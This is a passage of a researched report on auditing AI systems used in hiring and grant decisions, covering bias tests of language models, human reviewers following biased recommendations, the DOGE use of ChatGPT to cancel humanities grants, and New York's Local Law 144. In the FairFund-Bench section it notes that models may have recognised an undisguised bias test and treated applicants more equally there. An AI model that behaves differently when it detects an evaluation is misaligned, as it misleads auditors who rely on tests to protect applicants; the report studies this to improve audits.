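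An auditor could also easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for gender bias in the job lists. The models often suggested quite different jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé. But when Keita and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini the same prompt twice, the two lists differed about as much as the lists for men and women did. This check covered only eight résumés and one model, so it doesn't rule out a real effect elsewhere.

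The salary gap can't be attributed to gender alone, because the descriptive words differed along with the names. The researchers tested the effects of gender and wording separately with 300 résumés and four models. When the descriptive words were the same in both versions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models and had no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini. Words such as "decisive" raised the estimate in all four models, whichever gender the name suggested. The difference in the recommendations came mostly from the models repeating the words they had read. A real employer would face both effects if applicants or their referees describe men and women differently.

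Giving the models the role of an expert with fairness training narrowed the salary gap in some cases and widened it in others. Telling them to base the estimate on the name alone usually widened the gap, though this odd instruction practically tells them to rely on gender.

The models in this study are fairly old, and a salary estimate is not an offer. Still, the result helps explain why studies of hiring bias disagree. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured women for interviews, while this study found that models estimated lower salaries for women. Both could be true of the same model, so an employer that tested only its interview recommendations would not know how it would behave when helping to set pay.

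### How the form of the question changes the result

Results for newer models also depend on the task. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The applicants' names suggested their race and gender. The models rated some requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked others side by side, and divided $10,000 among applicants.

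The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over White ones when they rated requests one at a time. When they ranked requests, they placed Asian applicants slightly behind White ones and showed no clear difference for Black applicants. Whether an audit found an advantage or a disadvantage for Asian applicants would therefore have depended on the format it used. Lukk argues that this choice of format could explain many of the contradictions between earlier audits. In one of those audits, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when they chose from a group of candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when they assessed candidates individually.

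The division of money also depended on how obvious the test was. When the requests differed only in the names, most models gave everyone the same amount. In the disguised version, the requests also described different circumstances, which the researcher balanced across groups so that any effect of the names would still show. The average gap rose from $36 to $121 by race and from $25 to $102 by gender. The models may have recognised the undisguised version as a bias test, as those in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment did, or they may have learned in training to treat nearly identical cases equally. Lukk also considers the possibility that they split the money equally because that is the right answer when only the names differ. Whichever explanation is correct, the test with nearly identical requests underestimated the gap in more realistic ones.

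These gaps are small compared with the effect of other details. For example, applicants who had lost income through no fault of their own got $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused the problem. The study therefore doesn't suggest that current models discriminate heavily by race or gender when they allocate money.

### The case for testing outputs

Defenders of output tests can accept all of these findings and still argue that organisations should run the tests. The tests need few resources. Agarwal and colleagues ran all their evaluations on a single graphics processor, while a lender that waited for real decisions might need a year of applications. Organisations can also run the tests before anyone loses a job or a loan, so an employer can reject a bad product without using it on applicants.

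Output tests also avoid the missing data and small samples common in audits of real decisions, because the tester assigns the names and can create thousands of cases for any group. For a small employer, an output test may be the only firm statistical evidence available.

Many of the failures above also came from testing the wrong output or using the wrong measure, which better design can fix. Castleman and colleagues developed a method that works with an employer's own job postings, and an outside auditor can use it without access to hiring records or the model's training data. The auditor can create new résumés for each vacancy, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Testing the actual vacancy matters because an average over all jobs could hide the unequal selection rates that the researchers found in some occupations, such as software engineering.

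An employer that interviews 12 of 400 applicants could combine these lessons in one test:

1. Build a set of 400 applications for the real vacancy, some stronger than others, and disguise the test by balancing the names across levels of quality, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.
2. Have the model rank them with the instructions that recruiters will use, take the top 12, and calculate each group's selection rate.
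3. Repeat this many times with the names reassigned, since 12 selections are too few to compare groups.
4. Run some of the sets twice without any change, to learn how much the ranking varies by chance.
5. Compare everything else that recruiters or applicants will see, including summaries, reasons for rejection and suggested salaries.

A bad result in this test would be a strong reason not to use the model, because the employer would have to rely on its recruiters to notice and correct the disparity. A good result justifies less confidence, because the test covers only one vacancy, one set of instructions and the groups the tester thought to include, and its results apply only if recruiters follow the ranking. Once hiring starts, the employer can check whether they do by comparing the selection rates in the test with those among real applicants. If the real rates are much less equal, the cause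 could be the recruiters, differences between the applicants, or something in real applications that the test left out.

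## Whether a human reviewer catches the harm

A recruiter who spots a poor recommendation from a model can ignore it, and many organisations count on this. Anthropic and OpenAI require a person to review high-stakes uses of their models, and several laws rely on human review too.

A reviewer may know things the model was never given, such as that a local factory closed in 2023, which explains a gap in an applicant's work history. An applicant can also ask a person to reconsider, and someone is accountable if the decision was wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) lists similar advantages and cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. But it points out that review can correct a model's bias only if reviewers recognise it, and it tests experimentally whether people do.

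### A hiring experiment with biased recommendations

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 528 who gave usable data lived in the United States and were 39 years old on average. About half were women and 70% were White. They were not professional recruiters, though many had a little experience hiring or managing people.

Each participant screened candidates for four vacancies, drawn from 16 occupations. Eight were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the five candidates were qualified and one was not. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The résumés indicated race through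 names, all of them male, and through memberships of student and heritage groups. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could choose four of similar quality for each job.

Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often the White candidates got two of the three places.

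Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers had set in advance. Neutral recommendations named one White candidate and one from the other group. Severely biased ones named both candidates from one group and none from the other. Moderately biased ones favoured one group about as often as three real language models had favoured White candidates in a separate test. The table shows how often the AI favoured the White candidates and how often participants then did the same, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

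| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | Participants, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
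| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose the two groups about equally often. With moderate bias, their choices closely matched the AI's. With severe bias, they resisted slightly but still chose the AI's preferred group about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs. They followed the AI whichever group it favoured, so their own racial preferences can't explain the result.

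A person made the final choice every time, but these choices would still look bad in an audit. With recommendations severely biased towards White candidates for well-paid jobs, 95% of the qualified White candidates and 55% of the other qualified candidates would get an interview, an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio would be 0.71 with moderately biased recommendations and 0.99 with no recommendations.

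Doubts about the AI did not reliably protect people from its influence. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when a severely biased AI favoured the other group. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Perhaps they were alert only to the kind of bias they expected. Wilson and colleagues present these comparisons as exploratory. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

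The researchers also tested a possible remedy. They randomly assigned participants to take an *implicit association test* either before or after seeing the résumés. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate how closely they associate certain ideas, such as being White and having high status. Participants who took the test first chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, such as a Black man for a well-paid job, up to 13% more often.

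The 13% figure is best read as a promising trend, because the order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The figure also pools vacancies with and without recommendations, so it doesn't establish that the test helped people resist the AI. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so if the effect is real, a simpler reminder about stereotypes might work as well.

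### What the laboratory task left out

The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants who followed the AI didn't have to accept a worse one. Using a recommendation to break a tie is fairly reasonable in a single case, even though it produces a large disparity over many cases. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers don't correct a bias between close candidates, but not that they would follow an AI that recommended someone plainly weaker.

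Each participant also saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who used the same tool for months would have a better chance, though real bias is rarely so extreme. The candidates were invented, so nobody would lose a job or ask for an explanation. The researchers had told participants only that the study was testing whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's and saved time.

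The time limit was more realistic. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé to match the pace of real screening. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers discarded every trial in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. They also discarded trials affected by an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants. After both exclusions, 1,526 of the 2,300 trials remained.

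The results are strong evidence that a quick human check won't remove bias from a choice between similar candidates, but weaker evidence about professional recruiters, who know the job, can call applicants, and may have to defend their choice to a manager.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025. The recruiters worked in eight sectors, including healthcare and technology, and all had used generative AI in hiring. They overwhelmingly believed that they made the decisions and that AI only helped with minor tasks.

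Their descriptions of their work suggest that AI had more influence than this. They used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise résumés and interviews. By the time a recruiter chose between two candidates, AI output might have determined which skills counted and which of the candidates' answers the recruiter would read.

Many recruiters rarely checked the AI's work. One pasted AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. Another used an AI agent to screen applicants and said she could "almost blindly" forward the 15% it approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent followed her instructions.

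Mistakes in a scoring guide can be especially hard to notice. A director of recruitment described how his team used an AI-written guide without reviewing it. The seventh item didn't belong, so the team ranked candidates inappropriately. Even a recruiter who carefully compared each candidate with the guide would have repeated the error.

Several recruiters were also losing the skills or patience needed to check. One said of reading résumés by hand, "I'm not going to read that." Another, early in her career, worried that she would become unable to do her job without ChatGPT. Some had little choice about using AI, because their companies had made it a goal or applicants were using it to send far more applications.

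More human judgement did not always make hiring fairer. Recruiters who suspected that applicants had used AI to polish their résumés relied on gut feeling and on whether a person suited the company's culture, which can introduce other biases. In one case, ChatGPT's shortlist seems to have helped correct an executive's judgement. She had been reluctant to hire an applicant because a member of her team knew the person, but she reconsidered after the applicant made the shortlist and did well on an assessment.

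Surati and colleagues' interviews with 22 people can't establish how often errors get through, and they relied on what recruiters remembered and were willing to say. But they reveal that a hiring manager who receives only a summary may have nothing to check it against. Wilson and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this weakness because its participants had the full résumés in front of them.

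### The cancelled humanities grants

Review can also fail when the reviewer notices the mistakes. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, books and exhibitions. A federal court ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

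NEH staff had rated how closely each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting federal spending, then looked for more grants to cancel among those NEH staff had marked "not applicable". One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He told it to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to a list of court exhibits from ACLS, one of the organisations that sued.

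Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT, and neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, on the grounds that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the resulting list, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He saw that some made no sense. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its explanation showed no connection to DEI, but that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent out the notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

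They had also hurried him. The day before, Fox had told McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government from carrying them out. According to SDNY Blog, the court found no "meaningful review" of whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense. McMahon rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not officials, made the choices, and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. The officials therefore could not shift responsibility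 to the software, which is what defenders of human review would hope for, but the ruling came 13 months after the notices went out.

ChatGPT was only one influence on the list. Fox had also searched for words such as "equality" and "immigrants", and he and Cavanaugh later told the agency that they wanted to cancel any grant that didn't fit the administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived, so many would probably have been canceled whatever ChatGPT answered. The two officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and cared little whether those reasons were sound. McDonald did want to know whether they were sound, but he couldn't stop the officials.

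### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers sometimes correct an AI. The Home Office specialists and English social workers described earlier caught errors in AI summaries. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. They also cite a 2022 study by Cao and Huang, which found that people over-relied on AI less when the task was easy. In other studies they cite, giving reviewers an explanation of the AI's answer helped in some cases but not others.

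Whether a reviewer catches a mistake seems to depend mostly on having information that exposes it. A social worker remembers the meeting, and McDonald could compare each explanation with the grant description. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had the résumés, but the candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in the résumés showed that a biased recommendation was wrong.

A deployer can therefore help by giving reviewers the original material and directing them to what the model left out. In the earlier loan example, the bank's software could have listed every document the summary didn't mention, and the officer would have seen the hospital letter on the list. Checking a short list takes much less time than reading 30 pages.

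Surati and colleagues propose that recruiters explain their own reasoning before they see any AI content. A recruiter who has already noted an applicant's management experience is more likely to notice when the AI's summary omits it. But she has to read the application first, which uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. An employer could limit this step to a random sample and to applicants close to the cut-off, where a small bias is most likely to change the result.

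Reviewers also need enough time. Reviewing 400 applications at one minute each takes six hours and 40 minutes. An employer that allows one hour gives the recruiter nine seconds per applicant, and she can do little in that time except agree with the AI. More time alone is not enough, since participants in the experiment had about a minute per qualified résumé and still followed the AI.

The reviewer must be able to stop a decision, which McDonald could not do. If a manager can overrule the reviewer, the manager should have to record a reason, so that an auditor can later find the cases in which someone noticed a problem but was overruled. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly can lose money by disagreeing with the software. Surati and colleagues suggest rewarding meaningful checks instead.

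Even with all of this, a reviewer would need the employer's selection rates to detect a small difference in how the model treats men and women.

### How a deployer could measure review

The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers change. It is

*o* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*,

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of sound recommendations that they change by mistake.

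The override rate alone is a poor measure of review quality. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The first team corrects 50 of the wrong ones and changes 10 sound ones. The second corrects 6 and changes 54 sound ones. Both have an override rate of 6%, but the first catches half of the errors, while the second does no better than if it had picked which recommendations to change at random. A rate close to zero is still a warning sign if the deployer knows from other tests that the model is often wrong.

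The deployer should also calculate the rate at which reviewers overturn the model's rejections separately for each group. If recruiters overturn the rejections of 8% of men but only 3% of equally qualified women, the review adds a bias of its own.

To estimate *d* directly, a deployer can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Wilson and colleagues' experiment included an unqualified candidate to check that participants were paying attention, and he worked much like a planted error. Someone who picked three of the five candidates at random would have included him 60% of the time. Participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), so most of them were reading the résumés, but they still sometimes missed an obvious mismatch.

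Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the ones the deployer fears. A reviewer who catches a chef's résumé in a pile of nursing applications may still miss a summary that omits five years of management experience. The employer could plant the same omission in the files of invented men and women to learn whether reviewers notice it equally often. If it uses real applicants' files instead, it should correct the error before any decision takes effect, so that nobody loses an interview because of the test.

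Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. If they catch all 30 of 30 planted errors, they could still be missing up to about 10% of such errors. Reviewers who know a test is under way will probably be more careful than usual, so the employer should spread the errors over ordinary weeks.

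The time a reviewer spends on each case is useful mainly for finding reviews that can't have been genuine. If the log shows that a recruiter confirmed 50 rejections in two minutes, she didn't read the applications. A long time is harder to interpret because she may have left the window open during lunch. A record of whether she opened each original application would be more informative.

None of these measures shows how much the AI changed reviewers' decisions. To measure that, a deployer can withhold the AI's output from reviewers in a random sample of cases, as in the experiment's first condition. Suppose recruiters invite 25% of men and 25% of women without the output, but 30% of men and 21% of women with it. If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the output is causing the gap, even if every recruiter feels in control. An employer that withheld the output for a tenth of the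 400 applicants to one vacancy would have only 40 cases without it, so it would have to combine results from many vacancies, ideally comparing applicants within each job.

This last method is particularly useful for summaries. A summary makes no recommendation for a reviewer to override, so the override rate is meaningless. A council could randomly give some care managers the full pen portrait and others the AI summary, then compare the hours of care that men and women with similar needs receive. This trial would test whether the differences Rickman found change anyone's care.

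## What audits of real hiring decisions have found

Most of the evidence on AI in hiring comes from tests with invented applicants or invented vacancies. Two studies from 2026 examined real applications, one covering the customers of a single screening vendor and the other a public employment agency in Barcelona. In both, the overall figures looked fair but the more detailed figures did not. New York City now requires audits of some hiring tools, and several reviews have examined how employers and the city responded.

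### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* analyses 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics screened them all for 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings.

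pymetrics screened people with simple classifiers rather than language models, and it didn't read their résumés. The process had four steps:

1. The employer sent applicants to a website where they played 12 or 16 games, which measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning.
2. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database.
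3. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58.2% of applicants.
4. The employer decided whom to interview.

pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact in many of them. The table gives the number before and after they corrected for the large number of tests. The last column gives the share of each group's applications that went to the positions in the column before it.

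| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions that had enough data to test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. The affected positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications because they were popular. Popular positions also provide more data, so the statistical test is more likely to detect a disparity in them. If Black applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed.

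Only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men, so an audit by gender alone would have found little. But Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women. That figure is partly a result of the method, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so dividing applicants into more groups makes a low ratio more likely.

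pymetrics had tried to prevent such disparities. It aimed to remove bias from every model it produced, and outside researchers in a study it funded confirmed that it had constrained the seven models they inspected. The games also contain no overt information about race. One possible explanation is that the people who applied for a job differed from those on whom pymetrics had tested the model, but the researchers could not see how it had developed its models.

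The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

The study also treats the recommendation as the decision. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so the study assumes that a hiring manager would rarely look at someone pymetrics didn't recommend. That seems reasonable for such popular jobs, but the study cites another one, with fewer applications, in which candidates from the bottom half of a ranking still reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. Some of pymetrics's clients also received graded recommendations instead of a yes or no.

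### Applicants rejected everywhere

The researchers also looked for *systemic rejection*, which occurs when every position a person applies to turns them down. Some people will be this unlucky even if employers decide independently. If *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the selection rates of *k* positions, the expected share of people rejected by all of them is

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ).

For three positions that pass 60%, 50% and 40% of applicants, this is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%.

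Among pymetrics's applicants, 10% of those who applied to four positions were rejected from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected from all ten. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. A more careful comparison used the selection rates of the positions people actually applied to. For every number of applications, the share of people rejected from all their positions was higher than expected by chance.

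The 4% figure represents only about 21 people who failed every time, out of the 522 applicants who made exactly ten applications. The 10% figure represents roughly 3,600 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one pymetrics position, so the data can't be used to tell how they would have fared elsewhere.

Most of the excess probably came from different models using the same information, rather than from employers sharing a model. pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, but very few people were assessed by the same model twice. However, pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. One poor performance could therefore affect every application a person made during that period.

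The researchers compared these results with the large field experiment on Fortune 500 companies described earlier. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what would be expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the résumés in the field experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant might be rejected everywhere, even by employers that don't use pymetrics. The researchers acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding. They have good evidence that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but much less evidence about how many of them more varied screening methods would have accepted.

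A simulation suggests that few, if any, applicants were unsuitable for every job. The researchers took a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics score them with models for jobs they had never applied for. The results covered 939 people and 495 models, and every person passed at least 52 of the models. In a more realistic version, people applied only to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had really chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. Passing a model only brought an application to a recruiter's attention.

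This harm comes from the combined decisions of several employers. They could all reject the same individuals even if every position had an impact ratio of 1 for every group, so an auditor who examined one employer would find nothing wrong. US regulators collect workforce totals from large employers but can't use them to track an applicant across companies. The vendor can find the pattern much more easily because it holds the results from all its customers.

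It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Their errors are often correlated, which would tend to lead to repeated rejection of the same person. But Seshadri and colleagues found that trivial changes to a résumé could push it out of the top five. Such instability would make repeated rejection less likely, though it would also make each decision more arbitrary.

### Seven stages in Barcelona

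In Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona Activa's seven-stage process, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shortlists looked less equal once she separated the vacancies by pay and hours:

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
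| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

The total number of hires doesn't show this difference, because it counts a part-time job at €14,000 the same as a full-time job at €30,000. Before shortlisting, women were also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than for men, and women's average was lower in 15 of the 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

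Only 3.5% of non-binary candidates were shortlisted, compared with 11.9% of men, and the agency did not forward any non-binary candidates to an employer in five years. The numbers are small. About 10 of 285 non-binary candidates were shortlisted, and the men's rate would have produced about 34. The gap is too large to be chance, but the audit can't establish its cause.

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the records included nobody that age. The agency might not have reached them, employers or analysts might have excluded them, or someone might have removed them when preparing the data. Nobody kept a log of the analysts' age filters, which would have helped to explain the gap.

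Galdón-Clavell could not trace any of these gaps to a cause because records were missing and the vendor, TalentClue, withheld its ranking method, the weight it gave each factor, and any results of its own fairness tests.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points. The shortlists therefore seem to have become more equal, although changes in who registered could also have helped narrow the gap.

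Galdón-Clavell has a commercial interest in the subject. She is the founder and chief executive of Eticas.ai, which audits AI systems, and the audit used the company's own method. She also helped build a product for employers that have to comply with New York's law (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). Her recommendation that organisations monitor their systems continuously, with support from independent evaluators, could bring her company business. Her interest is a reason to examine the recommendation closely, but it doesn't change the shortlisting figures, and the European Union funded the research.

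She argues that an audit under New York's law would have found Barcelona's system fair. This is plausible for the gaps by salary, hours and age, which the law doesn't require auditors to examine. It is less certain overall, because auditors must break down results by race, and they measure whom a tool selects rather than whom the employer hires.

### What Local Law 144 requires

Both studies depended on organisations that were willing to share their records. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), in force since July 2023, was meant to make employers produce such evidence whether they wanted to or not. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an *automated employment decision tool* to choose people for jobs or promotions has three duties:

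- An independent auditor must test the tool every year and calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to its guidance, the audit requirement covers jobs in the city and fully remote jobs at employers whose only office is there. Each repeat violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. At the highest rate, a year of unlawful use of one tool would cost an employer $547,500.

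The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may then face action under other discrimination laws.

Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that invites the 12 highest-ranked applicants therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives its ranking the same weight as a recruiter's opinion doesn't. A tool that only summarises applications would probably fall outside the law because it produces no score or ranking, even if its omissions determine whom the recruiter invites.

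### How many employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

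The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report doesn't use such a tool, decided that its tool isn't covered, or hid a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. They asked the employers for corrections, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

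Some evidence suggests that employers withheld bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

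An employer has an understandable reason to keep a bad result private. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit that could cost far more than the city's fine, and if the employer publishes nothing, nobody outside the company can easily prove that it was required to publish.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, published by 31 organisations. The organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications. Not all such software ranks people, and not all of the companies hire in New York, so the rate of compliance is unknown. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although audits are required every year.

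In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable to the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because it is a share of audits rather than of individual ratios. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

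### What the published audits measured

Many of the published audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. When an auditor pools data from several employers, readers often can't tell how much of it came from that employer. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington that seem to share results from the same underlying analyses. About 62% of the audits did not identify the job for which the employer used the tool. Researchers could not use these documents to repeat the position-by-position analysis of pymetrics.

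An auditor without enough real data may use "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports used it. The rules specify little about what this data should be. In some cases, the auditor had a computer generate applicants' scores at random. With enough random scores, about half of every group will be above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 no matter how biased the tool is.

An auditor can calculate how far missing data on race and sex could change a ratio. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *p* pass, and the audit has *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If any or all of the unknown applicants could belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between

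*p* / (*a* + *x*) and (*p* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Suppose 40 of a group's 100 known applicants pass, and the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. The group's pass rate would be 27% if all 50 belonged to it and failed, and 60% if all 50 belonged to it and passed. If the most selected group had a rate of 45%, the reported ratio would be 0.89, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.59. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that assigning all the unknown applicants to one group is an extreme assumption. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

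*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law's rules also don't settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can even leave out data from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this.

### How the city enforced the law

The city relied largely on complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told a city council committee that the department she then led was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work. She said the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

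A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them or whether the law covers it. Complaints could also get lost. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

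The review called enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, which included better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

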